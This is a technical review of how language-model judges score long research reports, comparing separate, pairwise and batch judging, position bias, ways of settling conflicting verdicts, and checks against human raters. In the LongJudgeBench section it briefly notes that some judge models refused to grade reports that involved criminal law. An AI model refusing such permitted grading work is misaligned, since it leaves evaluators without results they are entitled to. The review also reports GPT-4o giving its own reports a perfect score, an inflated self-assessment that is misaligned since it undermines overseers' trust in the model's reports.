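With images, by contrast, ranking answers in a batch appears to work less well than scoring them separately or comparing them in pairs. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, judge answers to questions about pictures, charts and diagrams. Human reviewers accepted 79.3% of its pairwise verdicts and 69.9% of its separate scores, but only 62.1% of its batch rankings. Over six repetitions, it gave the same verdict more than half the time for 67.5% of pairs but only 41.8% of batches.

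These percentages are hard to compare because a full ranking can go wrong in more ways than a pairwise verdict. Ranking four answers involves six pairwise comparisons. A judge that gets each pair right 79% of the time, with independent errors, would get all six right only about a quarter of the time. Repeated rankings will also match less often, because four answers can appear in 24 orders, while a pairwise verdict has three possible outcomes. The lower figures therefore do not show that GPT-4V compares any two answers less accurately when it judges them in a batch.

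Reviewers also found more hallucinations in the batch rankings, including serious misreadings of the material. A similar mistake with research reports would be to credit report B with a forecast that appears only in report A.

### How one verdict can affect the next

A language model writes its scores one after another, and each score can depend on the earlier ones. A similar dependence appears in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026), which used a model to find the first wrong step in each of several mathematical solutions. The researchers placed the solutions in one prompt, marked the steps as correct or incorrect, and measured the probability the model assigned to those marks. The probabilities for a later solution depended on the earlier solutions and their marks.

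Judging several solutions in one prompt gave the model examples to learn from, but it also caused a failure. The combined score could become very high when every solution had the same label, regardless of where the real errors were, because the repetition itself raised the score. Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a correction for this.

Their model assessed marks that someone else had supplied, so the result does not directly apply to a judge that writes its own scores. But a similar effect is possible in batch judging. If the first three reports each get an 8, the judge may be more likely to give the fourth an 8 too, even if it deserves a different score.

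An evaluator can test whether the other reports in a prompt affect a report's score by placing the same report in two batches, one with strong reports and one with weak ones, in the same position each time. If it scores 6 in one batch and 8 in the other, neither number is a reliable measure of its quality. Repeating the test with ten or twenty reports would show how large the effect usually is.

### Position bias and how to reduce it

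Changing a report's position can alter its score even if the other reports stay the same. In the image study, LLaVA, an open-weight model, copied the sequence "ABCD" from the instructions as its ranking in 88.2% of responses. This is an extreme case from a weak judge, but GPT-4o also shows position bias. Wang and colleagues found that direct ranking, the most accurate of their list methods, also had the most position bias. In the programming study, even the larger models often changed their pairwise verdict when the two responses swapped places.

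When a prompt contains two reports, the usual remedy for position bias is to run both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This stops the bias from favouring one system, but it discards information when the judge is much more confident in one order than in the other.

Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when A comes second. Its written verdict is A in the first order and B in the second, which makes a tie. Averaging the two probabilities before deciding gives A 65%, so A wins. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, averaging first raised accuracy on one set of pairs from 56.7% to 73.1%. For GPT-4o, accuracy rose only from 88.1% to 88.4%, probably because its two verdicts conflicted less often. Like weighted scores, this method works only with services that return the judge's probabilities.

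Nine reports can appear in 362,880 orders, which is too many to try. Rotation needs only nine of them. The evaluator moves the first report to the end after each run, until every report has been in every position once. For reports A, B and C, the orders are ABC, BCA and CAB. If the judge adds 0.6 points to whichever report comes first, each report gains 0.2 points on average over the three runs, so the comparison is fair even though all the scores are slightly too high.

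Rotating three reports through the orders ABC, BCA and CAB mostly keeps the same reports next to each other. B comes directly after A in two of the three orders, and A never comes directly after B. If A is excellent and makes B look worse by contrast, rotation will not fully correct for it. Adding the reversed orders, CBA, BAC and ACB, also balances how often each report directly follows another. With larger batches, a fresh random order in each run is simpler and usually good enough.

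BatchEval's rules determine which texts share a batch but not their order within it, so an evaluator using it should shuffle each batch. Otherwise, software that fills a batch from the sorted groups could always place the texts in order of their earlier scores, and position bias would reinforce those scores.

### Putting several criteria in one prompt

"Batching" can also mean asking the judge about all the criteria for one report in a single prompt, instead of using a new prompt for each criterion. This is still separate scoring, because the prompt contains only one report.

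*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on answers to medical and scientific questions. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI. They decided whether each answer met each criterion. The researchers took the majority vote of three stronger models, including GPT-4.1, as the correct verdict.

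Asking about all the criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The judges were also less consistent when they repeated the task, again in seven of eight. Pairs of answers to the same question tied on total score more often in seven settings. Because the correct verdicts came from models, not people, the study can't show how far either approach is from human judgment.

The small judge also became more lenient. It accepted more criteria that an answer met, but also more that the answer did not meet. The increase was larger for criteria early and in the middle of the list than for those near the end. The total score is the weighted share of criteria met, so this leniency inflates it. With 30 equally weighted criteria, wrongly accepting three more adds ten percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

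This fits the results from RAND, where Claude 3.5 Haiku graded biology answers better when it scored one rubric item at a time and GPT-4.1 did not. Weaker judges seem to benefit more from separate prompts. But the RAND study compared scoring each item separately with giving one overall score from the full rubric, while Zhang and colleagues had the judge give a verdict on every criterion in both conditions.

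Judging each criterion in a separate prompt is more accurate, but it requires much more reading when reports are long. With 30 criteria, the judge reads a 9,000-token report 30 times, or 270,000 tokens, compared with 9,000 if all the criteria share a prompt. Groups of five criteria would take six readings. Zhang and colleagues tested only the two extremes, so an evaluator would have to test on a sample of reports whether such groups keep most of the accuracy. Changing the order of the criteria from one report to the next would prevent the same ones from always benefiting from an early place in the list.

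## When separate and joint judging disagree

A GPT judge can reach different verdicts on the same reports depending on whether it scores them separately or together. It might give reports A and B a 7 each on their own, yet pick A when it compares them. The evaluator then has to decide whether A is better or the two are equal.

The best-known early test suggested that it hardly matters whether GPT-4 scores answers separately or compares them in pairs. Zheng and colleagues had it judge six chat models' answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench both ways. When both methods named a winner, they named the same one 97% of the time. Each method also agreed with human experts on 85% of pairs, slightly more than the experts agreed with one another (81%). The researchers concluded that GPT-4 applies a fairly stable standard either way, and they used separate scoring in later tests because it needs fewer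 prompts.

But these figures leave out ties. With ties included, GPT-4's two methods agreed on only 70% of pairs. The table shows rough estimates, worked out from the published percentages, of what happened on the rest. It covers the first answers in MT-Bench and pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on answers.

| GPT-4's two verdicts on a pair | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
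| Same winner | 56% | 63% |
| Both a tie | 14% | 9% |
| One a tie, the other a winner | 28% | 25% |
| Opposite winners | 2% | 3% |

Separate and joint judging rarely picked opposite winners. When they disagreed, usually one gave a tie and the other gave a winner. Separate judging produced more of these ties. When ties are counted, it matched human experts on 60% of pairs, compared with 66% for joint judging.

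The six models also differed greatly in ability, which made many pairs easy to judge. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. A comparison of several strong research systems will consist mostly of close pairs, so it should produce more conflicts than MT-Bench did.

### A test with market reports

*MARGEN* (Koshkin, Dai and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest published test on long reports. Its system queries a database of Amazon orders and writes market reports of about six pages. For the test, the system wrote 20 reports from the same instructions. The reports differed because it explored the data slightly differently each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, both wrote and judged the reports.

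Claude first scored each report separately, rating from 1 to 10 how far it agreed with six statements about originality, support from the data, clarity, practical recommendations, balance and overall quality. It then compared the reports in pairs, several times per pair. A win counted as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and a report's pairwise score was the average of these results. Two people also rated every report separately on the same six statements, and the researchers averaged their scores.

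Claude's separate scores all fell between 6.5 and 8.25. They correlated with its pairwise scores at 0.43, and the pairwise scores correlated with the human ones at 0.60. Koshkin and colleagues used pairwise scores for most of their other results because they worried that separate scores in such a narrow range would miss differences in quality.

A correlation of 0.43 is weak for two sets of scores from the same judge on the same reports, since either set accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the other. But with only 20 reports, the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.73, so the two methods could be unrelated or agree fairly well. The correlation of 0.60 between pairwise verdicts and human scores has an interval of 0.21 to 0.82. The main text gives no matching figure for separate scores, so the 0.60 does not show that comparison was closer to human judgment. It is still encouraging,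 because the people scored the reports separately, so a shared method does not explain the agreement.

The narrow range may also be accurate, since reports that one system writes from one set of instructions may really be similar in quality.

Koshkin and colleagues also used comparison to check separate scores. Claude reviewed each draft while the system was writing, and the scores it gave rose from about 7 for clarity and 8 for layout to 10 within four rounds. Because the rise could have reflected a bias toward revised drafts, the researchers had Claude compare early and late drafts without telling it which was which. It still chose the later ones. The two methods agreed here, possibly because the drafts differed more than the finished reports did.

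### When the other verdict comes from a batch

Koshkin and colleagues used a non-GPT judge and compared reports in pairs rather than in larger batches. The tests that compared a GPT judge's separate and batch judgments of the same texts with human ratings used shorter texts, such as chat answers and summaries. In those tests, the batch judgments were usually closer to the human ratings.

Results from other models are less favourable to joint judging. *Likert or Not* (2025) had four models judge how relevant documents were to search queries in ten datasets. Scoring each document separately on an 11-point scale ordered the documents about as well as ranking them in lists. When the models ranked and scored documents together, significant declines in how well the scores separated relevant from irrelevant documents outnumbered significant improvements.

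When a judge ranks several texts together, a third text can also change the order of the other two. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had Llama 3 70B rank answers A and B together with a third answer, then replaced the third answer. The order of A and B reversed in 7.1% of cases when the third answer came last in the prompt, and in 13.5% when it came first. So if a batch ranking of two reports contradicts their separate scores, the evaluator should compare the two without the rest of the batch before trying to explain the conflict.

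### Counting the conflicts

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, give a formal definition of a conflict. Let S(A) and S(B) be the separate scores of two texts. Let C be 1 if the judge prefers A in a direct comparison, −1 if it prefers B and 0 if it declares a tie. The verdicts conflict if

- S(A) > S(B) and C ≤ 0,
- S(A) < S(B) and C ≥ 0, or
- S(A) = S(B) and C ≠ 0.

The conflict ratio is the share of pairs for which one of these holds. GPT-4's conflict ratio on MT-Bench was about 30%.

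Wang and colleagues measured the ratio on 10,800 pairs of answers to chat questions. Their judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 and also compared each pair in both orders. If the two orders gave different winners, the pair counted as a tie. The right-hand column shows the result after a correction to the scores.

| Judge | Conflict ratio, ordinary scores | Conflict ratio, repaired scores |
|---|---|---|
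| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |

The fix is to have the judge score each report out of 100 instead of 5, then to take the probability-weighted average of the possible scores, as Girrbach and colleagues did, and convert it back to the original scale. Two reports that would both have received a 4 out of 5 can then get different scores.

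For comparisons, the repair combines the judge's probabilities from both orders before picking a verdict, as the remedy for position bias does. This also reduces contradictions among the verdicts, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. With GPT-4o, the share of four-answer sets that contained a contradiction fell from 11.7% to 2.8%.

Fewer conflicts do not guarantee more accurate verdicts. A judge that always gave the longer report both the higher score and the win would have a conflict ratio of zero. GPT-4o's repaired comparisons matched the human-checked verdicts 81.5% of the time, up from 78.7% before the repair. But on the five-point scale, its repaired scores were closer than its ordinary scores to the human-checked ones in only 50.3% of cases, which is no real improvement.

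Most of GPT-4o's conflicts also remained after the repair. Some of them result from how a conflict is defined. Finely graded scores are almost never equal, so a tie in the comparison counts as a conflict even when the scores differ only slightly. Wang and colleagues suggest treating scores within a small margin as equal.

Separate and joint judging conflict much more often when the texts are similar in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy set, six models of very different ability each wrote one answer. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. GPT-5-Chat's separate scores agreed with its direct comparisons on 77.7% of the easy pairs but only 41.5% of the hard ones. For GPT-4o-mini, agreement fell from 70.2% to 33.8%, about the one-third expected by chance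 if wins for either answer and ties were equally common.

People are inconsistent on such pairs too. Feng and colleagues had different graduate students judge the same pair in opposite orders, and their verdicts differed on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. These figures include ordinary disagreement between people, whereas each model was compared with itself.

### Winners with almost equal scores

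In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) studied close pairs by repeating every judgment 50 times. Each of the 29 tasks had two good answers, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. On a ten-point scale, the two answers' average scores differed by a mean of 0.19 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini.

The judges still usually named a winner when they compared the answers, but not always the same one from run to run. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common verdict for that pair. The figure exceeded 20% for more than a quarter of the tasks and reached 56% for one. The order of the answers varied at random between runs, so position bias may explain some of these reversals.

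The scores don't quite support Yagubyan's argument that comparison can produce a winner where no difference in quality exists. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12. A judge with no preference would show a mean gap of about 0.1 from noise. The observed gaps are larger, which suggests that the judges slightly preferred one answer on many tasks. Most scores were also close to the maximum, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4, so a better answer had little room to score higher. Without human ratings, there is no way to tell whether the small preferences were right.

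The experiment shows the limits of a single run more clearly. A single score has a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, far more than the gap between the answers. A single comparison matched the most common verdict across 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 95% agreement took a majority vote over 11 runs on average, and 50 runs were not enough for the least stable tasks.

### Comparison reveals small differences, real or irrelevant

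The extra winners that joint judging produces are sometimes correct. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice when an assistant misuses what it knows about a user. In one example, a user first insists on an online course, then accepts a mix of online and classroom teaching. The good answer follows the new preference, while the bad one still follows the old one. The researchers made 403 such pairs and kept the two answers in each similar in style, completeness and factual accuracy.

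Five judges, none of them GPT models, scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. The good answer scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%. When the judges saw both answers together, they picked the good one 89.0% of the time.

The 26-point difference makes separate scoring look worse than it was. Separate scoring gave the bad answer a higher score in only 1.1% of pairs, while comparison picked the bad answer in 11%. Breaking ties at random would make separate scoring right on about 81% of pairs. Comparison still added information. Even if it was right on every pair the scores separated, it must have been right on at least 69% of the tied pairs to reach 89.0% overall.

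Tripathi and colleagues found the opposite problem with pairs of equal quality. They asked four Llama and Qwen models to judge answers only on whether they followed three formatting rules in the prompt, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. When both answers followed all three rules, judges who scored them separately gave them the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. Judges who compared them directly called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, and often preferred an answer because it sounded more assertive, wordy or flattering.

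In a second experiment, the researchers took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and rewrote the one the judge had not preferred to make it more assertive, complex or polite, with instructions to leave the facts alone. This reversed about 35% of preferences when the judge compared the two answers, but only about 9% when it scored them separately.

Stability alone does not make separate scoring better, because a method that hardly reacts to anything would also pass this test. But the separate scores did react to quality. When an assertive answer broke one or two formatting rules, separate scoring still ranked the correct answer first about as often as before, while comparison became much less accurate. The 35% may overstate the problem, because rewriting could have made some of the MT-Bench answers better for a human reader, in which case a reversal is not an error.

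The two studies' findings are compatible because they used opposite kinds of pairs. Liu and colleagues removed most differences in style, so the remaining difference was a real fault, while Tripathi and colleagues removed the differences in rule-following and left only style. In both studies, comparing the pair made the judge react to a difference that separate scores often missed.

Suppose report A's analysis deserves 0.3 points more than report B's, but both get a 7 when the judge scores them separately and rounds to whole numbers. A wins when the judge compares them side by side, which reveals a real difference that rounding hid. Now suppose B's confident tone raises the judge's opinion of it by 0.5 points. Both still get a 7 when scored separately, but B now wins the comparison by 0.2 points because of its tone, even though its analysis is weaker.

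The same GPT judge can show both effects. In their study of judgment distributions, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on RewardBench, which has 2,985 answer pairs with a known better answer. Many of its hard chat pairs contain a correct answer and one that only looks good. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy when it gave no reasons and the researchers used its probabilities to compare the answers.

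| How GPT-4o judged | Hard chat pairs | Reasoning pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored the answers in separate prompts | 79.8% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Scored both answers in one prompt | 70.8% | 92.4% | 87.6% |
| Named the better answer | 79.4% | 93.6% | 90.5% |

When GPT-4o scored both answers in one prompt, its accuracy rose on reasoning pairs and fell on hard chat pairs, so its overall accuracy barely changed. Asking it to name the better answer instead avoided the loss, so seeing two answers together does not necessarily make GPT-4o easier to mislead. This change may not help a weaker judge. Llama 3.1 8B got 58.8% of the hard chat pairs right with separate scores but only about 45% with either joint format, which is worse than guessing.

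### The same reversal in people

Psychologists knew about this kind of conflict long before language models. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the smaller dictionary and $27 for the larger one, while people who saw only one offered an average of $24 for the smaller and $20 for the larger.

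Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. When two dictionaries are side by side, people can compare the number of entries, and that difference outweighs the torn cover.

Some qualities of a research report are hard to judge without a comparison. A judge that reads one market report can easily detect an awkward summary, but it may have no basis for deciding whether three demand scenarios are many or few. If it also reads a report with only one scenario, it can count the three as an advantage. This would be a good reason to trust the joint verdict, provided that the number of scenarios matters for the question.

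The dictionary prices reversed completely, whereas GPT-4 named opposite winners on only 2% to 3% of pairs in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. Rounding cannot explain complete reversals, so an evaluator who finds many of them has reason to check whether the judge relied on different qualities in the two settings. Feng and colleagues found signs that a judge's criteria also shift within joint judging. When a judge wrote one rubric per question and applied it to every pair, its verdicts changed with the order 16.1% less often.

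### Settling a conflict

Before blaming the method, the evaluator should check that the two prompts ask for the same thing, because they often don't. In *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?* (2024), the prompt for separate scores requires an explanation, while the prompt for comparing two essays forbids one. If the criteria and the request for reasons match and the verdicts still conflict, the evaluator can take four steps.

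1. **Check for ties.** If the reports have the same separate score, the scores do not contradict the comparison and only fail to support it. Averages of repeated scores or weighted scores may show which report is ahead. In Wang and colleagues' test on RewardBench, GPT-4o's most probable score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs, and the weighted scores picked the better answer in 72% of these.
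2. **Swap the order.** The evaluator runs the comparison with each report first. If the winner changes with the order, the comparison has not settled the question.
3. **Repeat.** Ten runs in each order give 20 verdicts. A judge with no preference would favour the same report in 15 or more of them only about 4% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero is no substitute for repeating, because in Yagubyan's experiment GPT-4.1-mini still went against its most common verdict in 7.9% of runs.
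4. **Report no difference if the preference does not survive.** The separate scores and the share of runs each report won should accompany this verdict, so that readers can see how close the reports were.

A preference that holds in both orders and in all 20 runs is stable, but it can still be wrong, because a judge biased toward a confident tone will favor that tone every time.

Reporting no difference is reasonable because reversals on close pairs are normal, even for a good judge. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength θ and assumes

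probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

If the strengths differ by 0.2, A wins only 55% of the time, so the model predicts frequent reversals. If they differ by 3, A wins 95% of the time, and a reversal suggests something is wrong with the judge.

Brocai and Becker's experiments show the same pattern. GPT-5.4-mini compared pairs of school texts that teachers had rated for ease of understanding. When the two texts were swapped, it kept its verdict on 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the teachers' ratings and 66% of the closest pairs. Brocai and Becker then compared six judges on two sets of texts. Consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well a judge reproduced the human ranking, while consistency on close pairs correlated at only 0.25. An evaluator should therefore worry more about a few reversals between a good report and a poor one than about many between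 two good ones.

To compare whole systems, the evaluator should keep the results of all the runs instead of one winner per question. Suppose the judge prefers system A's report in 60% of runs on each of 40 questions, with 20 runs per question. A majority vote on each question would give A about 30 wins and B about five, with the rest tied, which would exaggerate a mild preference. The 15-out-of-20 rule would give A about five wins and leave 35 questions with no difference, which would hide a preference present on every question. A's share of wins across all runs, 60%, shows the judge's preference without either distortion.

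## Checking the judge against human raters

A judge that scores system A higher in every run can still be wrong about which reports are better, so the evaluator needs people to rate some of the same reports.

### Building the check

The sample that human raters score should include every system and many different questions. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models grade research ideas the way experts do. They gave three experts 72 ideas, one from each of six systems in each of 12 research fields, and left out the fields they had used to develop their own system's prompts.

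Once each report has a few raters, adding questions helps more than adding raters. If the judge agrees with people on 70% of 100 pairs, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. With ten pairs, it is about 28 points, and asking more people about the same pairs helps only to a limited extent.

Raters should not know which system wrote a report or how the judge rated it. Removing names may not be enough to hide the system. Liu and colleagues deleted system names, database identifiers and internal links but kept each idea's original format, so a rater who knew the systems might still have recognised some of them.

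Human raters and the judge should answer the same question, use the same scale, and see the reports in the same way, either one at a time or several together. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language-model judge's depth scores for reports from five systems, three of them versions of the paper's own, average above 99 out of 100. People have to score such reports on the same scale to show whether the reports are nearly perfect or the judge is too generous. Asking people which of two reports they prefer would not settle this, and people, like judges, can change their verdicts when they see reports together instead of one at a time.

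Each report also needs at least two raters, because their agreement with one another is the baseline for the judge. A judge that agrees with people on 65% of pairs is far below that baseline if people agree with one another on 90%, but close to it if they agree on 66%.

### The UN peacebuilding reports

*Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (Nemkova, Polat and colleagues, 2025), a study with the United Nations Development Programme, shows what happens when the modes differ. It describes a system that collects news, conflict data and economic indicators and writes a report on conflict and unrest in a country. GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMA 3 each wrote reports for 15 combinations of country and period, using two prompts, for a total of 60 reports.

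Two senior employees of the UN programme rated the reports independently. They first answered seven true-or-false questions about each report, such as whether it was relevant, avoided repetition and seemed complete. Then they compared reports in pairs and said which was more complete, which was more accurate and which they preferred overall. GPT-4o, LLaMA 3 and Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, judged the reports with the same questionnaire, but the paper gives only their scores on the true-or-false questions. The table follows the paper's text.

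| Rater and method | GPT-4o's reports | LLaMA's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, checklist | 62% | 64% |
| Experts, side by side | 76% | 24% |
| GPT-4o, checklist | 100% | 93% |
| LLaMA 3, checklist | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 2, checklist | 95% | 98% |

The checklist results clearly show score inflation. The experts found fault on almost three of the seven questions per report, while GPT-4o found no fault in its own reports.

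Because GPT-4o gave its own reports a perfect score, its verdicts also can't show which of those reports are better. A judge that always answers "yes" has a kappa of 0, while the two experts' kappa with each other on the checklist ranged from 0.50 to 0.61 across the groups of reports.

Whether GPT-4o also favoured its own reports too strongly depends on which expert result it is compared with. On the checklist, the experts scored LLaMA's reports two points above GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o scored its own seven points above LLaMA's. When the experts compared reports side by side, they clearly preferred GPT-4o's, and Nemkova and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's ranking matches the experts'. But GPT-4o's scores come from the checklist, so the experts' checklist scores are the fairer comparison, and on those the rankings differ.

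The experts' own reversal, from 62% against 64% to 76% against 24%, also reflects a change in the questions as well as the mode. The checklist is mostly about relevance, repetition and coverage, while two of the three side-by-side questions are about accuracy and overall preference, so a report could do worse on the checklist for repeating itself and still be judged more accurate.

The paper's text gives the 76% as the experts' preference for GPT-4o over LLaMA, but the table of expert results lists 76% and 24% under GPT-4o's first and second prompts, and 65% and 35% under LLaMA's two prompts. If the table's headings are right, the experts compared two reports by the same model and never chose between GPT-4o and LLaMA, so the finding on preference may not hold. The finding on inflation holds either way, because all the experts' checklist averages in the table lie between 60% and 64%.

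The wording of the checklist also caused problems. The experts marked reports down for repetition and for containing more than 10% irrelevant information, while LLaMA and Claude marked them down for not having more than 90% relevant content. Nemkova and colleagues suggest that people and models may have different priorities. But the two questions about relevance ask almost the same thing, so a report that fails one should usually fail the other. Testing the questions on a few reports first would catch duplicates like this.

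### LongJudgeBench

The UN study used two experts and one kind of report. LongJudgeBench, built by Chen and colleagues, tests eight judges on six sets of long texts. The 1,966 texts average about 9,250 tokens each.

| Texts | Number | Average tokens | Human raters per text | Judge's mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, first set | 200 | 18,013 | 3 | Separate |
| Research reports, second set | 640 | 10,131 | 2 | Separate |
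| Scientific surveys | 164 | 28,758 | 2 | Batch |
| Creative writing | 526 | 3,509 | 3 | Pairwise |
| Answers with long reasoning | 316 | 3,053 | 2 or more | Separate |
| Medical reviews | 120 | 4,764 | 8 | Pairwise |

Some of the human ratings were probably done quickly. Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 for at least two ratings of each of the 640 reports in the second set, or less than $1.80 per rating. The raters of the medical reviews earned about 100 yuan an hour, roughly $14. At that rate, $1.80 pays for less than eight minutes on a report of 10,000 tokens. The second set's raters judged structure, presentation and bias, not factual accuracy, but they still can't have read every report closely if their pay was similar.

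The table gives the percentage of the judges' verdicts that matched the human ones under four prompts: a plain one, one with a rubric, one with reference material such as an expert's report, and one with both. It leaves out creative writing, which has no reference material, so that all four columns cover the same texts.

| Judge | Plain | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 65.0 | 60.3 |
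| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8 | 58.0 | 66.5 | 64.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 59.4 | 62.3 | 61.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.0 | 62.1 | 67.4 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.5 | 55.2 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 47.4 | 49.0 | 54.8 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.9 | 52.5 | 47.9 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8 | 41.7 | 47.4 | 55.5 |
| Average | 52.6 | 55.4 | 58.7 | 57.9 |

With a plain prompt, the two GPT judges agree least often with the human raters. Even the best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, disagrees with about a third of the human verdicts. Qwen3-Max also gave 9.26 to the chemistry answer that people scored 5.87, so a judge can do relatively well at comparing pairs and still score a single text very differently from people.

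Chen and colleagues describe the overall average of about 56% as only slightly better than the 50% that random choices would get. This comparison makes the judges look worse than they were, because random choices would include no ties or failed calls. A judge's tie counts as an error unless people also tied the pair, and every failed call counts as an error. Some calls failed because the prompt was too long for the model, and others because the model refused to grade reports that involved criminal law.

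On the second set of research reports, GPT-4o-mini with a reference was right on only 24.4% of pairs, yet its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.24. A judge that always named a winner and was right on 24% of pairs would have a strongly negative correlation, so ties and failed calls must account for much of the gap between the two results.

GPT-5.2's results on the scientific surveys remain unexplained. With a rubric, it was right on 20.3% of verdicts about content, and its ranking correlated with the experts' at −0.34, so it tended to rank higher the surveys that the experts ranked lower. The prompt held four surveys totaling about 115,000 tokens, but length alone does not make the task impossible, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a correlation of 0.83 on the same surveys with a plain prompt. GPT-5.2 may sometimes have read the scale upside down, because 1 was the best rank and 4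 the worst. Reading a few of its explanations would show whether it did.

Rubrics helped most on the first set of research reports, where average accuracy rose from 54.8% to 70.8%. GPT-5.2 improved from 47.3% to 71.0% and GPT-4o-mini from 38.3% to 69.0%. With both a rubric and a reference, GPT-4o-mini reached 74.7%, the highest of any judge on these reports. GPT-5.2's rank correlation also rose, from 0.26 to 0.46, so the rubric did more than break ties. On the second set, the average rose only from 41.8% to 47.9%, and rubrics lowered accuracy on the medical reviews and on the content of the surveys.

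References helped more than rubrics on average, but about three quarters of the benefit from references came from the answers with long reasoning. The human label for those answers records whether the final answer matches the reference, so a judge without the reference lacks the information it needs. On the other texts in the table, references added about two percentage points and rubrics about three. Writing a good rubric therefore seems the better first step for someone grading research reports.

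Chen and colleagues also swapped the order of the two texts in the pairwise tasks. The table shows how often each judge picked the same position after the swap, reversing its verdict on which text was better.

| Judge | Creative writing | Medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 21.3% | 37.8% |
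| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |

GPT-5.2 changed its verdict on about half of the pairs when their order was swapped, so a single comparison by this judge means little. Position bias explains only part of its disagreement with people, because it also often disagreed with them when its verdict stayed the same. On creative writing, its overall accuracy was 52.7%, and its verdict changed with the order on 46.0% of pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs is 50%, since only one of the two verdicts matches the human preference. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs must therefore have been about 55%.

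LongJudgeBench has no human baseline on its own measure of accuracy, but the second set of research reports allows a rough estimate. The reliability of the two raters' average score was 0.76, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.61 between single raters. If two raters' scores correlate at r and follow a normal distribution, they order this share of pairs the same way:

share = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

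For r = 0.61, the share is 71%. The true figure is probably lower for reports on the same question, because they tend to differ less in quality than reports across the whole set. The best judge reached 57.1% on these reports, so it probably falls short of the true figure, but by much less than it falls short of 100%.

### Where GPT judges match experts

Two studies from 2026 found that newer GPT models agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science*, 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI compared ten pairs of research reports, with five people assigned to each pair. An automated research system had written the reports after running experiments. The raters used the same criteria as GPT-5.5 and didn't know which method had produced the ideas behind each report.

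In this test, GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 also picked the majority's favourite in eight of the ten pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well only about 5% of the time.

A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other just by always siding with the majority, so the gap between 68% and 58% doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is a better judge than an expert. Suppose 70% of experts would prefer report A. Two experts picked at random then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, while a judge that always picks A agrees with 70% of experts. GPT-5.5's figures are close to these. This agreement with experts is a good result for an evaluator who wants to know which report most experts would prefer, but ten pairs are too few to rely on.

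In *InsightPro*, the other study, three experts and several models scored the 72 research ideas on six qualities, including contribution, novelty and soundness. On average across the six qualities, GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and those of the smallest model, Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.43. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. Astra matched the experts' agreement with one another on every quality except soundness, on which the experts also agreed least.

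The ideas were shorter than research reports, and 72 are too few to establish a difference of 0.02. For a single quality, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.59 runs from about 0.41 to 0.72. Every system in the sample used Astra, so Astra wrote all 72 ideas, and the test can't show whether it favours its own work over another model's. A correlation also can't rule out score inflation.

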